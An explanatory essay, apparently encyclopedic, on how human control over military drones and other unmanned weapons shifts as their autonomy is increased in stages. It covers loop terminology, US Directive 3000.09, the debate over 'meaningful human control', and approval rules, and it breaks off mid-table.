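# Human control of military unmanned systems as their autonomy is increased in stages

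## Staged autonomy and the meaning of human control

An unmanned system is an aircraft, vehicle or vessel with no crew aboard. A person may steer it by radio, or software on board may do part of the work. Armed forces have operated such systems for decades, and they rarely automate every function at once. They let the software hold a course, then follow a vehicle that the pilot has selected, then select vehicles itself. Staged autonomy means adding, step by step, to the functions a system performs without human input, with each step meant to follow evidence from the last.

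In its Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap for 2013–2038, the US Department of Defense planned for "gradually reducing" the human control that its unmanned forces would need. A gradual reduction can be a safeguard, since people can see how one step went before they take the next. Critics fear that it also leads to weapons that nobody supervises, without anyone having decided on that outcome. Supporters and critics both say they want humans to keep control, but they have been arguing since about 2013 over what that would require.

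### Autonomy belongs to functions

A drone attack involves at least five functions: navigating to the area, detecting objects, tracking those that move, selecting a target and engaging it, by firing on it or flying into it. Software can perform any of these while a person performs the others. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) therefore treat autonomy as a spectrum across functions in *Meaningful Human Command*. The question of whether a drone is autonomous has no useful answer unless it specifies a function.

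The Switchblade 600 is an American loitering munition, a drone that can circle over an area and destroys itself in striking its target. In earlier versions, a pilot did nearly all the flying and chose the target. Guidance software took over for the final dive and could keep following the target even if the radio link failed, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, could already find and destroy radar emitters with no operator choosing among them. Target selection, the function that worries people most, was therefore among the earlier ones to pass to machines, at least for targets that reveal their position by transmitting.

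Two terms help in describing who does what. Engagement authority is the delegated power to decide that forces may attack a particular target. A human decision point is a moment at which a named person must decide, or can intervene, before the system goes further. Military writers sort weapons by where those points fall:

- In the loop: the system cannot engage a target until a person approves that engagement.
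- On the loop: the system engages unless a supervising person stops it.
- Out of the loop: after activation no person approves or can stop the individual engagement. Some writers say "off the loop" for the same thing.

On-the-loop weapons are old and common. Horowitz and Scharre's *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) counted at least 30 countries with supervised defences that shoot down incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft when a crew would be too slow to approve each shot. The loop terms are useful, but they are not agreed legal categories, as Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* points out. How much control people have depends on how a force uses the weapon and whether anyone could step in before it strikes.

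The same aircraft can be operated under more than one of these arrangements. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop. Its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final call to engage or abort, which would put the operator in the loop. According to Just Security, the drone can also run the entire mission cycle by itself. A force could therefore switch between these arrangements by changing its orders or a software setting, without visibly changing the aircraft.

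### The stages, and what people and software learn in them

Programmes differ, and some combine two stages, but the usual sequence has four. In a demonstration, developers show that a function works, normally on a range and against stand-in targets. In a supervised trial, military crews use it in conditions closer to real operations, with a person approving each engagement or ready to stop it. In limited fielding, a few units receive the system with a narrow operating envelope, which defines the area, time, target types and conditions in which they are approved to use it. In wider operation, more units receive it, and commanders may enlarge the envelope, reduce supervision, or do both. The system is supposed to pass a formal review, called an approval gate, before moving from one stage to the next.

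Enlarging a system's operating envelope and reducing human supervision are separate choices. A navy might send the system into busier waters but still require a person to approve every shot. Alternatively, it might remove the approval step and compensate by confining the system to an empty stretch of sea. Describing either change as "more autonomy" obscures what the navy changed.

The stages do not always follow one another in sequence. Project Agincourt is a 2026 Pentagon initiative to speed up the adoption of robotic and autonomous systems. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports on an October letter about the project, in which Owen West and Max Strasiser wrote that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems the Pentagon expands and which it cuts. Expansion would still follow evidence, but when the evidence comes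 from combat, limited fielding and the supervised trial become the same event, and the force learns what the system does while using it on real targets.

The learning phase is the period in which the software is still changing and its users are still learning what it does reliably. Developers gather examples that the software misread, retrain the model and issue a new version. Meanwhile, crews discover that the detector struggles in fog, commanders work out which missions suit it, and staff officers write procedures.

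Improving a machine can undo some of its crew's progress in learning to use it. A crew may spend months learning when to doubt a detector, only for an update to make some of that knowledge out of date, and the display may look exactly as it did before. Hepworth and colleagues write that commanders would need realistic training with their machines to understand the limits of a given system, and they warn against trusting a machine too much or too little. Operators with too much trust miss the machine's mistakes, while those with too little leave useful functions unused and add to their own workload. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately automation bias, and it is one of several limits on what a supervisor can do. Forces also need to tell afterwards whether the software or the crew erred, so they keep an audit log, a time-stamped record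 of what the system sensed and did and what its operators saw and ordered.

### The American definitions and a formation of tanks

The Pentagon sorts weapons by whether an operator or the weapon itself selects the target. Under Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system selects targets itself, but an operator watches and can halt an engagement. These definitions come from the 2023 version of the directive. In 2026, a White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update it.

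Semi-autonomous weapons correspond roughly to those with a human in the loop, and operator-supervised weapons to those with a human on the loop. The match is only rough because an operator may select a group of targets without approving each engagement within it, so a semi-autonomous weapon may still pick the individual object it hits.

Just Security discusses a case in which that looseness matters. Aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a drone swarm against it. The directive gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of a specific target group, so the weapon is semi-autonomous at launch. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The question is whether the drones may then search the area for single tanks that presumably belonged to the formation.

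If the operator selected those particular vehicles, the swarm cannot reliably identify them again, and its software is now choosing targets. If the operator selected "tanks in this area", the drones may continue. But under that reading, almost any autonomous weapon becomes semi-autonomous once someone names a class of object and draws a boundary around it. The directive's examples repeat the word "particular", which suggests a narrower reading, but the Pentagon has not said how tightly an operator must define a group. Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous affects how much senior review it needs before fielding.

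Specialists disagree about whether fully autonomous weapons are in use. Hepworth and colleagues think it would be difficult to name one that any force has successfully deployed. Just Security discusses several candidates. The Harpy arguably meets the Pentagon's technical definition. Russia's V2U, a loitering munition deployed in February 2025, can reportedly select and engage targets with no operator involved. Some analysts think the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone used in Libya's civil war, operated there as a fully autonomous weapon, though its manufacturer disputes this. The disagreement is partly about evidence, since the claims about the V2U come from Ukrainian intelligence, and partly about what "fully" means.

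Under American policy, the people who command or operate any of these weapons must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its use of force. The standard does not require approval of each engagement. The United States has deliberately kept it vague because, as its UN mission explained in 2016, the right level of judgment varies with the setting in which the weapon operates.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

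Article 36, a British non-governmental campaign group named after the treaty provision on legal review of new weapons, introduced the rival phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper on UK policy. The paper set three requirements. The operator and those who plan an attack need adequate information about the target area, the mission's objectives, the weapon's effects and why any specific object has been suggested as a target. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome. Richard Moyes, who coined the phrase, wanted the control to apply to "individual attacks", and much of the later dispute concerns those two words.

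The phrase "meaningful human control" caught on quickly, and by May 2014 it was a major theme at the first UN talks on autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. Horowitz and Scharre found three worries behind its appeal: that nobody would be accountable when a machine hit the wrong target, that people would give up moral judgments that belong to them, and that a malfunctioning weapon might strike many wrong targets before anyone could act. They also noticed that its supporters meant two different things by it. Some meant a way of designing and using weapons so that forces can obey the existing laws of war. Others wanted an additional rule that would forbid a weapon lacking such control even if its use could comply with every existing rule.

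Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, doubts that Article 36's requirements form a distinct standard. Commanders already have a legal duty to gather information about a target. Requiring a positive human action before each engagement would secure control, but it would cancel the speed advantage that forces want from autonomy. She argues that accountability applies after an attack and has no effect on how the system behaves. This last objection seems too quick, because a commander who expects to answer for a strike has a reason to set tighter limits beforehand. Trabucco proposes looking for control in design and operational planning as well as at the moment of engagement. For example, a planner who keeps a weapon out of cities exercises some control over it before an operator is involved.

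Diplomats have since changed their wording, and the UN expert group now refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Wood (2026), a philosopher who defends a broad reading of the older phrase, suspects that some states had come to find it too political. No treaty defines either phrase. In November 2026 the convention's review conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons but did not decide whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

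### One drone and several tests

Suppose a crew launches a drone to attack radar emitters inside a defined area for 30 minutes. The drone carries one warhead. Its receiver compares signals with a stored list of military radars, and it dives on the first match. After launch the crew is out of the loop, because it cannot see what the drone has detected and cannot call it back. Under the American definitions the drone is most likely an autonomous weapon, because the crew specified a class of object and a place but did not select a particular radar.

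The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of experts critical of such weapons, proposed a strict test in 2014. A commander must have full awareness of the target area, take an active part in the attack with time to deliberate about the target, and be able to suspend or abort the attack quickly. The radar drone fails all three requirements. It comes closer to passing Article 36's original test, because launching it is a positive action and the crew can be held accountable for what follows. But that test also requires the planners to know why a specific object has been selected as a target, and at launch no object has been selected.

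Horowitz and Scharre object that hardly any weapon in history would pass the 2014 test. A catapult crew could not call back a stone and had no live view of where it would land. They therefore started with weapons that forces already use without controversy and asked what the people using them have in common. They compared soldiers storming a building, pilots firing at aircraft beyond visual range, crews launching torpedoes and the supervised defences of ships and bases. From these cases they identified three components of human control. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, operators have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful. Third, developers have designed and tested the weapon, and trainers have prepared its operators, so that the operators control its use effectively.

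Information is the most important component of meaningful human control. Someone who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on has fired every shot, but nobody would call this meaningful control, because the person knows nothing about what the shots do. The crew of the radar drone can meet the information requirement even with no radio link if they know which radars operate in the box and tests have shown how well the receiver tells military signals from civilian ones, but not if they drew the box on a map without finding this out.

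Horowitz and Scharre regard a definition of human control as impractical if it excludes uncontroversial weapons. Under a test built from accepted practice in this way, whatever forces have come to accept will tend to pass. This is a drawback because staged autonomy changes what forces accept.

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven derived two conditions for human control from a theory of responsibility. In that theory, a person controls an action when it comes from a mechanism that is the person's own and that responds to reasons. Tracking requires that the system respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, including plain facts such as "this object is a tank". Tracing requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of the situation. The radar drone can meet the tracing condition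 if a commander understands both the weapon and the place. The tracking condition is harder to meet because the drone responds to a signal, which is only a stand-in for the reason to attack, namely that an enemy air defence unit is there and that hitting it will not kill too many civilians. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons would fail this condition because they cannot follow the reasoning that international law demands or adjust to morally relevant changes around them.

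Wood responds with the example of a thermostat. He sets his office to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, forgetting that this will be too cold for a visiting colleague with a medical condition. The thermostat cannot respond to this reason for turning up the heat, but Wood still controls it and is at fault for forgetting. He adds that no law requires a weapon to track reasons either, because people have the duty to reason and weapons only execute processes.

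Wood argues that control can be meaningful without direct intervention, since people exercise it before launch. Hardware sets outer limits, so a drone with a range of five miles will not attack a city fifty miles away. Commanders then choose the place and time, and set which sensor readings count as a target. He describes an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but cannot reliably tell them from bulldozers or farm machinery. Its users can keep it away from farmland, or send it at night, when tanks are still out but farmers are indoors. By this test, the radar drone is under control because of the box and the 30 minutes. Wood assumes that users act in good faith, and he sets aside systems that keep learning during a mission, whose behaviour could drift from what anyone had tested.

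Wood's argument does show that humans can control a system without a radio link to it, but it is weaker on what that control is supposed to cover. He says that a man who fires blindly into the air controls his weapon, and is using it with criminal negligence, but does not control where the bullets land. Campaigners for meaningful human control care mainly about that outcome.

Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing meaningful human control with meaningful human command. They think control assumes close supervision, which is not possible in combat because an enemy jams radio links and waiting for a person slows the response. Their proposal is modelled on mission command, in which a senior officer states the purpose and limits of an operation and leaves the method to subordinates. The commander would give a machine the same kind of order and remain accountable for the result.

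They illustrate this with a fictional example of the system working as it should. A ground vehicle is evacuating a wounded soldier, and the commander has told it to report, with a recommendation, any detour that would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7 per cent. The vehicle requests guidance, but its message does not get through, so it goes ahead because delay would endanger the soldier. The commander approves the decision once contact returns.

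The example is less comfortable when applied to a weapon. Suppose the radar drone detects a strong military signal just outside the box in the 31st minute. For Wood, the box and the half-hour limit are the control, and a drone that crosses either is no longer under control. Under meaningful human command, one could argue that crossing them served the commander's purpose of destroying the air defences. Hepworth and colleagues do insist on certified limits and on legal and ethical guardrails, and their story is about saving a life, but they do not explain which limits a machine may relax when it cannot reach its commander and which it may never relax. The radar drone is also too simple for their scheme, which requires a machine that can interpret an order and plan accordingly.

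The tests differ more if one fact changes after launch. In the 20th minute, an enemy crew drives a radar van into a hospital courtyard and switches it on. The signal matches the list, and the drone dives. Under the 2014 test, the commander would have had to be able to stop it. Tracking has failed, because the decisive reason against attacking had no effect on the system. Horowitz and Scharre would ask whether the crew had enough information at launch, including about the hospital, to judge the attack lawful. Wood would ask much the same and add that a smaller box or a shorter time might have prevented the strike. The kind of machine Hepworth and colleagues envisage might hold off and report, if it could recognise that the order did not cover this situation. They concede that researchers have not yet defined what it would mean for a machine to understand an order, or measured such understanding.

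These differences hardly matter when the drone is confined to a patch of empty sea for half an hour. In that easy case, Horowitz and Scharre, and Wood, seem to have the stronger argument, because a rule that prohibits the drone would also prohibit torpedoes and many missiles that forces cannot recall. But neither test sets a numerical limit. Horowitz and Scharre ask for "sufficient" information, and Wood says that precautions must become more extensive as the time and distance between release and impact grow, but does not say when no precaution would be enough. An operating area the size of a province, open for a week, would still have limits in space and time. Staged autonomy expands those limits one approval at a time, and each expansion makes what the crew knew at launch a less reliable guide to what the drone will encounter.

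## Who decides what in a strike, and how each stage moves the decisions

A strike involves several decisions besides firing. People decide beforehand what their forces may hit, where and until when, and someone must judge afterwards whether the attack worked. Giving a weapon more autonomy removes few of these decisions but moves most of them to other people, who make them earlier and know less about the scene at the moment of impact.

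### Nine decisions in one attack

The person who releases a weapon may have had little to do with choosing the target, even in a crewed aircraft. Suppose a pilot flies at night, in heavy rain, to bomb a military compound. The briefing package contains a description of the compound, its coordinates and aim points, a weather forecast, the recommended weapons and an estimate of the harm to civilians. Specialists have already checked the target. Once the pilot is within range, the onboard computer suggests when to release the bomb and the pilot authorises it. Satellite navigation then guides the bomb down. The pilot never sees the compound through the cloud and so cannot update the estimate of civilian harm.

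An attack contains at least nine decisions, and different people usually hold them:

| Decision | Who normally holds it | What that person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Mission approval | A senior commander, with legal and intelligence advice | The military purpose, the applicable rules and the weapon's record in similar conditions |
| Target type | The commander, within what developers built the weapon to recognise | Which civilian objects the sensor could mistake for the target |
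| Area and time | The commander | Who lives, works and travels there, and how soon that could change |
| Detection | An operator, or software whose sensitivity developers set | How often the sensor misses objects or reports false ones in this terrain and weather |
| Identification | An operator or analyst, or software using the developers' criteria | Current images or signals, and confirmation from another source |
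| Expected civilian harm | The commander, using specialists' estimates | The people and buildings nearby, and the effects of the warhead |
| Weapon release | The pilot or operator, under the commander's authority | Whether the target and its surroundings still match what the commander approved |
| Abort | The operator or commander | New facts, and the last moment at which a command to stop will work |
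| Damage assessment | Analysts, sometimes with troops on the ground | What the weapon hit, whom it harmed and whether a second strike is necessary |

Developers influence how a system detects and identifies targets without knowing about the particular attack. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* lists their choices, including the learning technique, the training data and how the screen presents information. Unrepresentative data can make the software misidentify targets, and a badly designed screen can overload operators or bias their decisions.

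Commanders face a related problem when software recommends the target. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, describes a commander who receives a recommendation at 2:47 am, with a confidence score of 0.94, from a model supplied by an ally. The ally's intelligence staff, none of whom the commander has met, spent 16 hours studying the target's pattern of life. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise.

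The article proposes a script of five questions for the legal officer. One is whether the evidence establishes a lawful target independently of the AI, and another is where the data behind the recommendation came from. Five questions in 30 seconds leave six seconds for each question and its answer. That is enough time for a commander to learn whether someone has already done the checks, but not enough for anyone to do them.

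### How authority reaches the weapon

Governments and senior commanders hold engagement authority first and use rules of engagement to pass down only part of it. These rules state when, where and against whom units may use force, and can reserve hard cases for a higher rank. An officer might have the authority to hit a vehicle in open country but need a general's approval if estimated civilian deaths exceed a set number. The Cove suggests a similar rule for strikes that software recommends, in which a second officer would have to agree if, for example, the probability of civilian harm exceeded a threshold. The unit would set in advance how much delay this may add.

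Air defence uses a shorter form of delegation called a weapons control order. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at any aircraft they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at aircraft they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. A change from "weapons tight" to "weapons free" therefore lets crews fire at an unidentified aircraft even if they have learned nothing new about it.

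The operating envelope translates the delegation into coordinates, hours and target types that software can apply, but it leaves out some of what a person would understand without being told. A lieutenant ordered to destroy vehicles on a road knows that a column of refugees changes the situation, and can radio back to ask. Software applies only the conditions that someone has expressed as sensor readings, and an exception for a driver who seems to be surrendering is harder to express that way than a boundary on a map.

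Finally, the operating mode determines whether a person must act before each shot. A commander who switches a weapon to automatic exercises engagement authority in advance, over attacks whose details nobody yet knows, and remains answerable for doing so.

Armed forces have not worked out what each combination of targeting phase, tempo and AI role requires of a commander. An article in The Cove argues that Australia should publish a matrix of five phases, three tempos and three roles for AI (supporting a decision, recommending it and executing it). The article leaves the Australian military to set the standard for each of the 45 combinations.

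### Ships and missile batteries

Air-defence crews have worked with such modes for decades. Phalanx, a radar-directed gun, is a warship's last defence against missiles. In manual mode, a sailor must give the command to fire. In automatic mode, the gun searches for targets, tracks and evaluates them, and fires by itself.

The US Army's Patriot surface-to-air missile system divides the work similarly. In semi-automatic mode, the computer evaluates the threats and an operator must order each engagement. In automatic mode, the system launches at threats that meet its criteria unless an operator stops it.

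Aegis, which links the radars and weapons of American cruisers and destroyers, offers finer control. Its crew can enter rules, called doctrine statements, that combine features such as a contact's speed, altitude, distance and identity. In the more manual modes, a sailor must still order the launch against a contact that fits the rules. The ship launches without a further order in the most automatic mode, although the crew can intervene. In that mode, the captain mainly decides which rules to approve and when to activate them.

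Captains accept this because missiles arrive so quickly. If a ship's radar first detects a sea-skimming missile 25 kilometres away, the missile arrives in 83 seconds at 300 metres a second, or in 28 seconds at 900. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory cite point defence as a case where real-time supervision may be impossible, and say that control set in advance may then be the only feasible kind.

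Conditions at sea also make advance decisions easier to get right. Few civilian objects fly at a warship at that speed and height, the weapon defends a small area, and the crew can leave automatic mode once the danger has passed. Automatic defences can still hit the wrong target, as when land-based Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Supporters of autonomy often cite these defences as a precedent, and they are a good one for weapons used in similar conditions, but not for a drone that hunts vehicles on land for hours.

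### One patrol in three versions

In an invented example, a brigade has four armed patrol drones, each carrying two small missiles. The drones watch a river valley, six kilometres by four, where enemy rocket launchers mounted on lorries stop to fire. At 06:00 the commander uses reconnaissance pictures from 05:30 to approve a patrol that will last until 10:00. A missile takes 15 seconds to reach the ground. Over two years the manufacturer releases three versions of the drones' software.

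In version 1, a drone that detects a launcher sends the operator a picture and holds its fire until the operator approves. In version 2, the drone sends the same picture but fires after 20 seconds unless the operator vetoes the shot. In version 3, the drones attack any vehicle in the valley that their software classifies as a rocket launcher. The operator can recall the whole flight but receives no notice of individual attacks.

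| Version | Which decision moved | Who makes it now | How much earlier | What can change between decision and impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: approval of every shot | None; this is the starting point | The operator, from a live picture | The operator decides about 15 seconds before impact | The vehicle drives off, or someone walks towards it |
| 2: 20-second veto | The decision to fire | The commander, by activating this version; the operator can only stop a shot | Up to four hours; the veto expires 15 seconds before impact | Civilians arrive, or the launcher's crew surrenders, and the operator does not notice in time |
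| 3: listed target type in a set area | Final identification, the check for civilians and the abort of a single shot | Developers, through the software's criteria; the commander, through the area, hours and target list | Months for the criteria; up to four hours for the limits | Refugees enter the valley, friendly troops capture a launcher, or a similar-looking lorry arrives |

Version 2 moves the decision to fire from the operator to the machine, though the change looks small because the same operator sits at the same screen. Version 3 removes the remaining chance to correct that decision. The American classification also changes between versions 1 and 2. Version 1 is a semi-autonomous weapon if the operator selects each target. Version 2 is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which the 2023 definition counts among autonomous weapon systems, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance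 for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported.

The Pentagon approved a revision of American targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the revision describes a similar future step, from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may describe current practice, but Directive 3000.09 does not require it, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

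The operator also has less time to veto a shot than the stated 20 seconds. If the picture takes two seconds to reach the screen and the veto takes one second to travel back, 17 seconds remain, or about four seconds per picture if all four drones send one at once. If the operator falls behind, a launcher survives a little longer in version 1, but in version 2 a shot goes ahead without the operator having examined it.

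Approval can be just as rushed. The Cove cites press reports that Israeli personnel spent about 20 seconds considering each target from Lavender, an AI-supported targeting database, before approving it. The Israeli military called the reported figures baseless. According to the Asser Institute's *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, it is unclear whether either a power to override or a duty to approve each target would be enough for meaningful human control. Given the reported figures, that doubt is reasonable, but the two designs still differ when the operator does not respond, because the strike goes ahead unless it is overridden in one and does not go ahead without approval in the other.

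In version 3, the software's errors can determine what is struck. Suppose that 1,000 vehicles cross the valley during the patrol and 10 of them are launchers. If the software recognises 90% of launchers and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for launchers, it will flag 9 launchers and about 10 harmless lorries, so more than half of the flagged vehicles will be the wrong ones. The operator can reject the lorries in version 1, but in version 3 each of them could be struck.

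If the commander waits until the road has closed to civilians and only 30 other vehicles remain, the same software would flag 9 launchers and, on average, 0.3 lorries. The commander has greatly improved identification without changing the software, just by choosing when to use it. But the improvement lasts only while the road stays closed, and nobody is checking that it does.

### Abort, lost links and silence

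An abort command works only up to a certain moment, which depends on the weapon. An operator can call off a drone that has not yet fired. After release, a crew can steer some missiles towards an empty field but cannot divert an unguided bomb. The operator therefore needs to know when it is too late to abort, and a screen that still shows an abort button after that moment is misleading.

When a drone loses its radio link, as happens daily in Ukraine because of jamming, its operator can no longer approve or veto a strike. Developers must therefore program the drone's response beforehand. It might circle until contact returns, fly home, land, disarm its warhead or continue the attack. Engineers use "defaulting to safe" to mean that a system takes the least harmful action when it lacks information or develops a fault.

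The least harmful action depends on the situation. The patrol drones should probably hold fire and return along a route that avoids houses and friendly troops. A loitering munition that cannot land might need to disarm itself and ditch in a lake. For a ship with a missile 28 seconds away, holding fire could be the most dangerous choice. Boardman and McNeish list programmed responses and abort criteria among the ways a chain of command can control a system it cannot supervise.

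Under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, a semi-autonomous weapon aboard an unmanned system must not select and engage targets that an operator had not already selected if communications fail or deteriorate. The Switchblade's pursuit of a vehicle after losing its link fits this rule because the pilot had already chosen the vehicle.

The rule therefore bars a system that has lost its link from attacking new targets, but an approval already given remains in force. If a school bus stops beside the chosen vehicle after the link fails, the operator's approval still applies. The rule could change when the Pentagon updates the directive, which the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also made subject to annual review.

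Version 1 of the patrol drones launches a missile only when the operator sends a signal, so silence always counts as refusal. In version 2, silence counts as consent. A silent operator may have studied the picture and agreed, or may have been looking at another drone. The screen may also have frozen, or an enemy may have jammed the link. Without further information, the drone cannot tell these cases apart.

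Developers can narrow the ambiguity, but each fix uses up some of the time the veto was meant to save. They can make the countdown run only while the console keeps confirming that the link works and the picture is on display. This rules out a jammed link or a frozen screen, but not a distracted operator. They can also require the operator to press a button marked "seen". This rules out an absent operator, but an operator may press the button out of habit, and the design becomes nearly as slow as one that requires approval.

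Firing by default causes less expected harm than holding fire only if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × W, where p is the probability that the flagged object is the intended target, M is the harm from failing to shoot a real target, and W is the harm from shooting the wrong object. In the open valley, where p is a little under one half, missing a launcher would have to be more than about 1.1 times as bad as hitting a harmless lorry. On the closed road, it would only have to be more than about a thirtieth as bad.

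Silence as consent is easy to defend for a ship under missile attack, because p is usually high and M includes the lives of the crew. It is very hard to defend for the patrol drones in the open valley, where a launcher that escapes may be found again later but killing a lorry driver by mistake cannot be undone. The comparison also leaves out the law, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, even if the average outcome is favourable.

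### Judgment exercised in advance

Supporters of version 3 can argue that people did judge its attacks. Developers decided what counts as a launcher, and the commander decided where and when to look for one. *Autonomous control is human control* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), makes a strong form of this argument. It says that because people write the software, its instructions embody decision processes that humans defined, though these need not be the processes a human would follow.

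This argument applies better to a Phalanx gun, whose firing criteria engineers can write down as speeds and angles, than to a trained image classifier. The patrol drones distinguish launchers from lorries by a rule that nobody wrote. It emerged from the examples and training method that developers chose. In choosing them, the developers exercised judgment about data and error rates, but none of them considered whether to attack a particular lorry beside a particular farmhouse.

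A Just Security article defends a more careful version, in which control consists of many judgments made during design, command and operation. Operators may have the least control, since fatigue, overload and machine speed limit what they can do. A commander who restricts the area, hours and targets may have more control than someone with a last-minute veto, and the example of the closed road in the valley supports this. But the article acknowledges that commanders rarely know fully how a system will perform or how its surroundings will change.

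The best objection is that a judgment about a class of targets does not settle whether a particular attack is lawful, because the deciding facts may not exist when people set the limits. The law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. It also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. In version 3, no person is watching who could notice either problem.

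Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) use three concerns to separate meaningful control from the perfunctory kind: whether a weapon can comply with the law of war, whether someone is accountable, and whether machines that choose human targets violate human dignity. By those measures, control that ends with planning is too permissive, and it also weakens accountability. In the case of the tank formation that scatters before a swarm arrives, the commander approved only the original target. If the swarm then unlawfully strikes tanks it found afterwards, it is unclear, according to Just Security, whether or how the commander would be legally responsible.

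Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, bases the objection on experience of close combat. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers infer which from behaviour and context. Ramos argues that software compares patterns and cannot make that inference, however much data it has. He allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less ambiguity.

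His own story is also part of the reply. In August 2009 he was leading a Ranger platoon in the mountains of Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. A person had judged that particular attack as it happened, with experienced men and several sources of information, and was still wrong.

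Ramos concludes that software should flag contradictions in the evidence while a person keeps the decision, which seems right for the fight he describes. His mistake shows that a person can still be wrong when approving a strike at the last moment, but it does not show that approval several hours earlier would do better. He at least had current reports to weigh and could immediately tell his commander that the decision had been his.

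An artillery crew chooses the point of impact, and its shell is in the air for perhaps a minute, whereas the commander of version 3 chose an area of 24 square kilometres for four hours. This difference weakens the comparison defenders can also draw with shells and other weapons that nobody can recall. Design and command can amount to human judgment over an engagement if the people involved considered the facts their decisions depended on and had good reason to expect those facts to hold until impact. That might be true of a closed road for half an hour, but it would not be true of an open valley for a whole morning.

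Dividing judgment among many people also leaves gaps where nobody makes a decision. The developers may assume that commanders will keep the drones away from ordinary lorries. The commander may assume that testing covered lorries, and the operator may assume that the commander asked about this. Even if each of them acts sensibly, nobody has decided what to do about lorries. Boardman and McNeish warn of "nominal human control", where people are present mainly to satisfy policy or absorb blame and have little power over the result. An operator who can recall the flight but sees none of its attacks is close to this.

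Boardman and McNeish say that control set in advance is meaningful only if it accounts for possible moral, ethical and legal contingencies. Before the patrol drones take off, someone would have to write down what they should do about an ambulance, a surrendering crew, a captured launcher and a lorry carrying pipes. No such list will be complete. When something not on the list appears in the valley, version 1 sends a picture and waits, while version 3 fires if the vehicle looks enough like a launcher.

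## Approval rules between the stages

If the patrol drones in the river valley were American, version 1 could go through the Pentagon's ordinary approval process. Version 2 would also need three senior officials to approve it, once before formal development and again before fielding. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, requires this extra review.

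The directive does not rule out any kind of weapon. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office in charge of the 2023 edition, made that point when he presented it and called it "not a major policy change". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that some news reports have wrongly described American policy as a ban. The directive sets out an approval procedure, so its value as a safeguard depends on which weapons must go through it and what officials must see before they approve them.

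### Who signs and what they must see

A weapon's class determines whether it needs the senior review. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt, but only if its developers intend it to have no autonomous mode. A drone with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs the review even if its crews expect to approve nearly every shot. That matters for aircraft such as the Altius, which crews can operate in more than one way.

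The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) also partly resolves the case of the tank formation that scatters before a swarm arrives. Its glossary excludes general classes of targets, and specific types such as a particular model of tank, from the term "specific target group". An operator who only orders drones to attack "tanks in this area" has therefore not selected a target in the directive's sense, and the weapon is most likely autonomous. The glossary does not settle whether the swarm may seek out and attack single tanks from a formation that the operator did select.

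Before formal development, an autonomous weapon outside the exemptions needs approval from the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. It needs a second round of approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The other two offices review the weapon both times, so they can compare the result with what its developers promised. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists advises the approving officials.

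In the largest programmes, formal development begins at Milestone B, when the Pentagon commits to engineering a product it intends to buy. In other programmes, it begins after the preliminary design review. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, not for tests, exercises or experiments. A weapon that troops will use in operations must go through the approval review even if it is called a prototype.

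| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
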